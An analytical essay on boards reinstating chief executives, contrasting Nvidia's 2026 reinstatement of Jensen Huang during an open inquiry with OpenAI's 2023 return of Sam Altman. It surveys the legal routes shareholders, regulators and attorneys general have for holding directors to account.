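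Huang acknowledged that week that buyers had diverted Nvidia chips to China, after earlier saying there was no evidence of this. If he had told the directors the same thing, they would need to know what he knew at the time. Nvidia's controls would have failed if he had been honest but poorly informed, whereas a lie would undermine the board's main reason for reinstating him.

If the directors heard all of this in November, their minutes should show it, and they can argue that they forgave Huang's past omissions because he had since been frank. If any of it was new to them on 3 December, they declared themselves satisfied too quickly. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators may therefore eventually see what the directors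 knew when they voted.

Members of both parties criticised both Huang and the board. Bill Hagerty, a Republican, gave the board an F for its succession planning. Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, proposed subpoenaing every director, and Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed to consider it. Warren later said Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress". The business professor John Busenbark argued that the directors may have thought they were ending uncertainty and accommodating Trump, but had neglected the company's long-term stability. An investor sued the directors on 4 December, partly for reinstating Huang before the investigation ended.

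In response to the hearing, Nvidia said Huang's testimony had reaffirmed its commitment to national security and export controls. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how the board had handled his departure and return.

The directors can offer a fuller defence. They questioned Huang themselves, consulted the government on a risk they could not assess alone, kept Jones as chair and let Kim continue investigating. They can still dismiss Huang as chief executive if Kim finds serious misconduct, but they gave him back a board seat that only shareholders can take away.

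### The terms of Altman's return

Under OpenAI's agreement of 21 November 2023, Sam Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Greg Brockman returned to the board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board and Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. According to news reports at the time, Altman also agreed to an investigation into his conduct. When the new board formally took over on 29 November, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat.

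Both sides gained from these terms. Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The outgoing directors kept D'Angelo, who knew the allegations first hand, on the board and secured an inquiry that Altman could not supervise as a director. D'Angelo's presence was particularly useful because an entirely new board would have had to learn about the allegations from documents, from people who had left and from Altman himself.

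The directors could not easily have reversed Altman's return after the review. If WilmerHale's findings had been damning, they would have had to dismiss a chief executive whose staff had threatened to leave when he was last dismissed. In March 2024 the special committee recommended, according to OpenAI, that the board "endorse the November 21 decision to rehire" him and Brockman. The directors had more freedom over Altman's board seat. He regained it only after the review, and Brockman did not regain his.

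OpenAI also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo to its board on the same day. It adopted new governance guidelines and created a committee on its mission and strategy. Nvidia's board has added nobody except Huang since it accepted his resignation.

The order in which a board investigates and decides limits what it can honestly claim. The last row of the table shows a third order, which neither company followed.

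| Case | Order of events | What the board can claim | What it cannot claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dismissal on 17 November 2023. Agreement on return on 21 November. Inquiry from 8 December to March 2024. Board seat on 8 March | A review after his return found no conduct that required removal, and he got his board seat back only once it was complete | The findings informed the decision to rehire him |
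| Nvidia | Inquiry announced on 8 November 2026. Resignation on 12 November. Refusal on 17 November. Return to every post on 23 November. Inquiry still open | The directors questioned him, consulted the government and let the inquiry continue | Investigators have cleared him |
| Findings before return | Departure or leave. Inquiry. Findings. Decision on return | The directors decided on the basis of tested evidence | The company avoided months of uncertainty about its leader |

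### Conditions for a return

A board that cannot wait for an investigation's findings can still make the chief executive's reinstatement conditional. It should settle the conditions before he returns, because he will have less reason to accept them afterwards.

- Interim status. The board appoints him only until the investigators report, and names the person who will take over if it does not extend the appointment. At a full meeting of Nvidia's 11 directors, six would now have to vote to dismiss Huang. Under an interim appointment, a majority would have had to vote to keep him.
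- No board seat for the time being. He can attend meetings when the directors invite him, but has no vote and no automatic access to board papers about the inquiry.
- Limits on authority. He takes no decisions about the inquiry, its witnesses or the staff who check his compliance. At Nvidia, the new committee could also approve sales that raise export-control questions. At an AI developer, a safety committee could approve releases.
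- A separate chair. This person sets the agenda, meets executives without the chief executive present and receives the investigators' updates directly.
- A scheduled review. The directors fix a date and decide beforehand which findings would end the appointment, such as proof that he lied to them during the meetings about his return.

The board should appoint someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the chief executive to check each condition. It should also publish as many of the terms as it can, so that staff and investors will notice if it drops one.

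A board that gives a reinstated chief executive back their board seat can ask them to sign a resignation from the board in advance. Delaware law lets a director's resignation take effect on a stated event, such as dismissal as chief executive. The director may be able to withdraw the resignation before that event, so the board would need legal advice on how far it could rely on it.

The main objection is that a weakened leader may serve the company worse than a trusted one or a new one. Customers placing large orders want to know that the person making promises will be there to keep them. Executives may delay decisions or start competing for the job, and a chief executive on probation may favour quick results over sound ones. He may also refuse the terms. Huang had such strong support by late November that he could probably have bargained hard over them.

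These drawbacks are real, but an unfinished investigation weakens a chief executive whether or not the board sets conditions. Huang returned with his full titles and still faced senators who openly doubted that he should have the job. Narrow conditions can even help him, because the board can show customers which decisions remain his. Nvidia could have kept him away from the investigation and sensitive exports without restricting his control over chip design.

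Altman ran OpenAI for more than three months without a board seat, and the company completed its delayed share sale during that time. This is only weak evidence that placing conditions on a reinstated chief executive is harmless, because losing the seat did not limit his authority over staff or products, and stricter terms might have caused more trouble. If the directors conclude that nobody could do the job properly under the conditions they need, they should keep the interim chief executive until they have the investigation's findings.

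## Holding the board to account

Outsiders can replace directors, read their papers, sue them or question them under oath. Who may do each of these things depends largely on whether the organisation has shareholders. No outsider, however, can order Nvidia's directors to dismiss Jensen Huang, and no judge has ruled on whether OpenAI's directors were right to dismiss Sam Altman or to take him back.

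### Voting against directors

Shareholders need no evidence to vote against a director. At many large companies, a director who gets more votes against than for must offer to resign, although the rest of the board may decline the offer. Shareholders can also nominate rival candidates, which takes money and a persuasive case.

A protest vote can work without unseating a director. In March 2004, while the lawsuit over Michael Ovitz's severance was still under way, Disney's shareholders withheld about 43% of their votes from Michael Eisner, the chief executive and chair. Eisner kept his board seat, but the board removed him as chair that evening, and he stepped down as chief executive the following year.

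Nvidia's next annual shareholder vote is due in June 2027. Joon Kim's investigation may have ended by then, so shareholders could use his findings to judge the reinstatement. But seven months is a long time to wait if the directors made a serious mistake. A protest vote would achieve less at OpenAI and Anthropic, where ordinary investors choose few or none of the directors.

### Access to the board's papers

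A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing can demand to inspect the company's books and records before deciding whether to sue. This is often the only way to see documents early, because in a derivative suit the company usually does not have to hand over any until a judge has refused to dismiss the complaint. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, the shareholder needs a proper purpose. Investigating misconduct qualifies if the shareholder has what Mondaq calls a "credible basis" to suspect it, which is much less than proof.

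Delaware judges used to let shareholders read emails when they could not find answers in formal board papers. Perkins Coie (2025) cites a 2019 ruling about the software company Palantir. Companies complained about the cost of such demands, and some announced they would reincorporate in other states. Schwartz, Frawley and Weinberg (2025), in *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms*, write that legislators swiftly passed Senate Bill 21 to stop these departures. The governor signed it on 25 March 2025.

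Delaware law now lists the records a shareholder may inspect. According to JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*, they include minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received, three years of annual financial statements, and the questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose their ties. The list does not include emails. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes that shareholders can sometimes obtain other records, but they must show a compelling need and give clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. If a board kept no minutes, a judge can order the company to produce whatever records served the same purpose.

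Nvidia's shareholders therefore have a good chance of seeing the minutes of the November meetings at which the directors accepted Huang's resignation and later reinstated him. They would find it much harder to get any messages between directors and the White House, although the government's influence is one of the main things they would want to investigate. According to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), the change is likely to help companies that keep thorough and consistent board papers.

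### A derivative suit, step by step

Shareholders bring derivative suits mainly because directors are unlikely to sue themselves or a close colleague.

1. Ownership. The shareholder must have held shares when the alleged wrong took place, and must keep them until the case ends. Anyone who sells out in disgust loses the right to sue.
2. Demand. The claim belongs to the company, so the shareholder must either ask the board to pursue it or explain why asking would be futile. Few ask, because Delaware courts treat the request as a concession that the board can consider it fairly, and the business judgment rule then protects a refusal.
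3. Futility. In a 2021 case about Facebook, the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to examine the directors one by one. A director cannot judge the request impartially if he or she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who does. If this is true of at least half the board, the shareholder need not ask.
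4. Pleading. The complaint must give particular facts about particular directors. Calling the whole board loyal to its chief executive is not enough.
5. The company's response. Even if the suit survives, the board can appoint a special litigation committee and ask the judge to end it under the *Zapata* test.
6. Remedy. Any money goes to the company, often from the directors' insurers. A settlement may also require new committees or policies, and a judge must approve it.

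Most large companies' certificates of incorporation also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder who shows only that directors rushed a decision has therefore not shown that they face a substantial likelihood of liability.

### The duty to oversee known risks

Directors can also breach their duties by failing to act. A shareholder lawsuit over such a failure is called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations over payments to doctors. The shareholder must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The judge in the 1996 case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

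Plaintiffs have had more success since 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court revived the suit against Blue Bell's directors. Boeing's directors settled a similar claim for $237.5 million. Tian and the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld applied these cases to Nvidia in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (2026), an article they wrote the day before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. They asked who had conducted the review that cleared Megaspeed and whether the reviewers had reported to independent directors or to management. Huang contributed to Sonnenfeld's forthcoming book, so Sonnenfeld was not a hostile critic.

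The New York Times reported suspicions about Megaspeed in October 2025. In May 2026 a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) alleged that Huang was too close to Megaspeed's head. If the directors never discussed either report, a judge might infer that they had ignored warnings. If they received the compliance review and believed its finding that nobody had diverted chips, the claim against them would probably fail even if the review was wrong.

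The Court of Chancery held in January 2023 that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. An officer's duty mainly covers their own department, while a chief executive's covers the whole company. But the board can still prevent shareholders from pursuing such a claim. Two months later, the judge dismissed the claim against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problems. The claim against Fairhurst also failed, because those directors could decide for themselves whether to sue him.

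It is less clear how far the duty covers the safety of AI models. Delaware judges have mostly applied it to breaches of law and have been reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging business risks. California's SB 53 may bring more of AI safety under the duty, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A board that knowingly let its chief executive break the framework would be ignoring a breach of law.

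### Independence after Senate Bill 21

Senate Bill 21 also rewrote section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which covers transactions in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a personal interest. The law now protects a transaction with an officer from most challenges if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. At a listed company, judges must presume that a director who is not a party to the transaction is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A challenger can overcome this presumption only with substantial and particular facts. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) lists the "perks" of this status first among five features of the new rules.

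This brings Delaware's test closer to Nasdaq's. Harvey Jones's long service alongside Huang might once have been enough to make a judge doubt Jones's independence, especially if the two were also friends. A shareholder would now have to show much more to overcome the presumption that he is independent.

Academics argued that SB 21, which amended the Delaware General Corporation Law, unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's power to do justice in individual cases, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. The court also upheld the law's application to earlier events, as Perla, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*.

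Nvidia's directors could argue that reinstating Huang falls under section 144 because he gained from it personally. It is less certain whether the presumption also applies when a judge decides if a demand would be futile, because section 144 concerns transactions, not decisions about lawsuits.

### The complaint against Nvidia's directors

Rob Jennis, trustee of a trust that owns Nvidia shares, filed a derivative suit in the Court of Chancery on 4 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang* report his main claims:

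- The directors breached their duties by reinstating Huang before their own investigation had ended, and relied on President Trump's endorsement instead.
- They did this after finding that Huang had lied to them for a year.
- Huang breached his own duties by concealing his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.
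- Nvidia's losses may include a $290 billion plan to buy back its shares, which the board authorised when the concealment had inflated their price.
- At least half of the directors cannot act independently of Huang.

Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and a spokesperson for Huang declined to comment. The board said when it reinstated him that it was satisfied that he had been candid.

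Jennis has to show that at least half of the 11 directors, meaning six, could not judge a demand impartially. Huang is almost certainly one of them, because he is accused of deceiving the company. Jennis therefore needs five of the other ten.

Jennis's best facts are about timing, and nobody disputes them. The board hired investigators, ruled out Huang's return, and reversed itself six days later while the investigators were still working. If the minutes show that directors had concluded Huang had lied for a year, the directors will struggle to explain why a few meetings restored their trust. Nvidia's announcements contain no such conclusion, so Jennis will need evidence that the directors reached it. His claim against Huang also looks strong on the facts, since Huang told senators under oath that he had not informed the board of the relationship. But that claim belongs to Nvidia, and an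 impartial board could choose not to pursue it, or wait for Kim's findings.

Jennis's weakest argument is about the directors' independence. Jennis contends that each director's vote to reinstate Huang "confirms that the board acts at his direction". Delaware judges rarely accept this reasoning, because directors have voted for almost every decision that shareholders challenge, and it would therefore make almost every demand futile. The same board had also accepted Huang's resignation and publicly refused to take him back. If the directors gave way to Trump, that is evidence of government pressure, not of dependence on Huang. Jennis could argue that they acted in bad faith by putting the president's wishes first, but the directors can answer that a company which needs export licences has a business reason to consider those wishes.

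The damages are also hard to prove. If Huang deceived the directors, they did not know the share price was inflated when they approved the buyback, which helps clear them of that part of the claim. Nvidia would have lost money only on shares it bought at too high a price. The reinstatement briefly pushed the share price up.

Jennis sued 11 days after the reinstatement, which left little time to obtain board papers first. He may be able to amend his complaint if they become available. His criticism of the board is reasonable, but he has not yet explained why each of five directors besides Huang could not consider it fairly.

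### The suits in San Francisco and the late report

Investors can also sue for their own losses. To win a securities fraud case, they must show that the company knowingly or with extreme recklessness made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. At least four such suits against Nvidia are pending in federal court in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize 'gold mine' in Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Investors have 60 days to apply to be lead plaintiff. The role usually goes to the investor with the largest loss, who will then probably file a fuller complaint.

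Huang's testimony to Congress has helped the investors. He told House members that he personally knew of evidence of chip diversion by early 2026, yet an Nvidia spokesperson still described the diversion claims as debunked in October 2026. The investors have a promising case if both statements concern the same shipments. But if Huang knew only about buyers other than Megaspeed, Nvidia can argue that the spokesperson's answer about Megaspeed was accurate.

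The investors will find it difficult to prove what caused their losses. Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor, thinks the fall in Nvidia's share price after Huang resigned could be a serious problem for them. Nvidia can attribute some of that fall to fear of losing Huang rather than to a false statement about chips. Any payment would come largely from Nvidia, so people who still own its shares would help to compensate those who bought at the wrong time.

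Other shareholders have brought derivative suits in the same court. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026) reports that Steve Schnipper filed one on 18 November, alleging that Nvidia's filings and proxy statements misled shareholders about Megaspeed. He seeks damages and governance reforms. According to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*, another investor accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warnings about Huang.

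These suits could undermine the one in Delaware. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court dismissed a derivative suit against Walmart's directors because a federal court in Arkansas had already rejected other shareholders' arguments that asking the board to sue would be futile. The Delaware plaintiffs had spent years obtaining board papers, while the Arkansas plaintiffs had sued without them. The dismissal of a hasty complaint in San Francisco could likewise block a better one in Delaware if the two make the same claims.

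Reed Kathrein, a lawyer at a firm looking for Nvidia investors to represent, told The Straits Times that the derivative claims are particularly strong because the board reinstated Huang without fully addressing the underlying problems. He has an interest in saying so, and his confidence looks premature given the demand requirement.

On 4 December, Nvidia announced that its quarterly report would be late. It admitted that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top", as Dina reported, and planned to file within the five-day extension the rules allow. The company had not missed such a deadline since 2006, when a review of its share options led it to correct earlier results (Inquisitr, *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%*, 2026). This time Nvidia says it has found no errors in its published accounts.

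The admission matters because the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its controls, and plaintiffs will ask what Huang and Colette Kress knew when they signed. It is less damaging to the other directors. A hotline that failed to pass reports to the right people is evidence of a poor reporting system, but a Caremark claim requires showing that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or ignored what was reported to them.

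### Regulators and legislators

Unlike shareholders, the SEC can ask a court to bar a person from serving as an officer or director of any public company. It sought such a bar against Elon Musk in 2018, after he wrote on Twitter that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. Under a settlement reached within days, Musk remained chief executive but gave up the chair for three years, Tesla added two independent directors, and he and the company each paid $20 million. But the SEC had to allege a breach of securities law, and it could not have sued merely because Tesla's board was too loyal to him.

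According to The Jerusalem Post, the SEC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and Congress are investigating matters connected to Nvidia. Such investigators can obtain evidence that a shareholder could not, but they may keep it secret for years.

Congressional committees can hold hearings without having to prove anything first, and they can subpoena testimony and documents. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that senior Democrats on two committees had opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia. That inquiry is limited because members of the minority party usually cannot issue subpoenas alone.

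Congress also cannot dismiss a chief executive, but pressure from its members can influence a board. *Republican Senator Calls on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Resign* (Gil, 2026) reports that Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the banking committee, said on 10 November that Huang had "got to go", and that House Republicans threatened to subpoena him. The board accepted Huang's resignation the next day but took him back after the president pressed for his return. Politicians from the same party pushed the board in opposite directions, and neither side had to explain its evidence to shareholders.

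### Who can challenge a charity's board

A charity has no shareholders to vote, demand records or bring a derivative suit. Its beneficiaries usually cannot sue either, because there may be millions of them and none has a personal claim to its assets. Donors can sometimes enforce conditions they attached to a gift, but otherwise courts tend to treat the money as no longer theirs. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general and to any director willing to sue colleagues.

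An attorney general can bring about a change of leader. Letitia James of New York sued the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights nonprofit, in 2020 over misspending by its executives. Wayne LaPierre, who had led it for three decades, resigned in January 2024, days before the trial. A jury found him liable, and a judge later barred him from paid work there for ten years. James had strong evidence that executives had used the charity's money for private spending. It would be much harder to act against a charity's board for keeping a leader it should distrust if no money had been misused.

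The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their bargaining power over OpenAI's restructuring to obtain the conditions they agreed in 2025, but they did not publicly challenge the board's decisions to dismiss or reinstate Altman. Like James, both are elected and have many charities to supervise, so they may prefer negotiating with one of the country's best-funded companies to fighting it in court.

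OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Delaware law limits this right to shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI, 2% is worth billions of dollars, so very few investors qualify. Many of Anthropic's investors have qualified since it went public. The people the public purpose is meant to protect cannot bring these suits at either company.

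### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020, and as a donor he tried to enforce its purpose in court. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. By April 2026 he was asking the court to direct any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from its board. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of trying to slow down a competitor.

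The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had dismissed Musk's claim for breach of fiduciary duty in 2025, so the jury never considered the claim closest to a complaint about the directors' conduct. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that he had filed his remaining claims too late. Statutes of limitations set deadlines for lawsuits, which often run from when the claimant knew or should have known of the alleged harm. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm in 2019, five years before Musk sued.

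The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments, whether Altman had been honest with the 2023 board, or whether a donor could ever persuade a court to remove a director. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, which would first have to decide whether Musk sued too late. The verdict also does not bind California's attorney general, who has ten years to sue over charitable assets.

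Musk got neither money nor Altman's removal, but his lawsuit put sworn testimony about the 2023 decision on the public record.

### What each route can do about a leader

Courts seldom decide who should run a company. They may rule on whether a vote to dismiss was valid, but a judge who finds that directors chose badly usually awards money. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a director only in narrow circumstances, such as after an earlier judgment that the director was disloyal. A chief executive removed from the board in this way could still keep the job of chief executive.

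| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Possible effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Shareholders with voting rights | Nothing | New directors, who can dismiss or appoint |
| Books-and-records demand | Shareholders | A proper purpose and, for misconduct, a credible basis to suspect it | None directly, but it may supply evidence |
| Derivative suit | Long enough holders of shares | Futility, then a breach of duty | Damages owed to the company, or a settlement that limits his role |
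| Securities suit | Investors who bought or sold | A false statement, intent and a resulting loss | Pressure to leave, from cost and publicity |
| SEC action | The SEC | A breach of securities law | A court order barring him from public companies |
| Charity enforcement | State attorneys general | Misuse of assets or a breach of duty | Removal from a charity, by order or settlement |
| Legislative inquiry | Committees of Congress | Nothing | Public pressure |

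A board is hardest to challenge when it does nothing. A vote to dismiss or reinstate a chief executive is dated and may have minutes that explain it. If directors never discuss an untrustworthy chief executive, there is no decision to challenge, so shareholders have to rely on a Caremark claim. The law therefore gives a nervous board some reason to avoid the question, which is a poor incentive at a company where delay could be dangerous.

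### Proposals for stronger accountability

The SEC could require a listed company that reappoints a departed chief executive to explain what has changed, what inquiries are still open and who outside the company asked for his return. Under such a rule, Nvidia would have had to publish an account that shareholders could check. Lawyers would probably draft these statements cautiously, and companies would have to withhold some facts until investigators finished, but even a cautious statement would tell shareholders more than the two sentences they got. The rule would not cover OpenAI while it remains private.

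Delaware could restore access to directors' messages when a board dismisses or reinstates a chief executive. Such a narrow exception would avoid most of the cost that led companies to lobby for Senate Bill 21. The objection is that directors would telephone one another instead of writing, or speak less frankly when they most need to argue. Tesla and SpaceX have also shown that companies unhappy with Delaware can leave, so its legislators may not want to reverse any part of the law.

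States could also let more people enforce an AI developer's public purpose, perhaps by lowering the 2% threshold or giving former directors the right to sue. But competitors could misuse a broader right to sue, a risk illustrated by Musk's case, since he owned a competing AI company. California partly addresses this risk by letting its attorney general authorise a private person to sue over a charity's assets and supervise the case. The attorney general can refuse permission to competitors, but could also refuse it to inconvenient critics.

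Legislators could also make directors of frontier developers legally responsible for overseeing catastrophic risk, whether or not the chief executive breaks a specific law. This would give directors a strong reason to ask about safety tests and to act on bad answers. It might also fill the minutes with warnings that nobody reads, and drive away careful people who do not want to be sued over a technology that experts cannot fully predict. Legislators could reduce that problem by protecting directors who obtained independent technical advice and recorded why they followed or rejected it.

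Giving attorneys general more money and technical staff would help most at OpenAI's nonprofit, where hardly anyone else can sue. But officials with more power over a frontier developer's board could use it to favour a leader they like. Trump's part in Huang's return makes that worry realistic, so officials who gain any new power should have to publish what they asked the directors to do.
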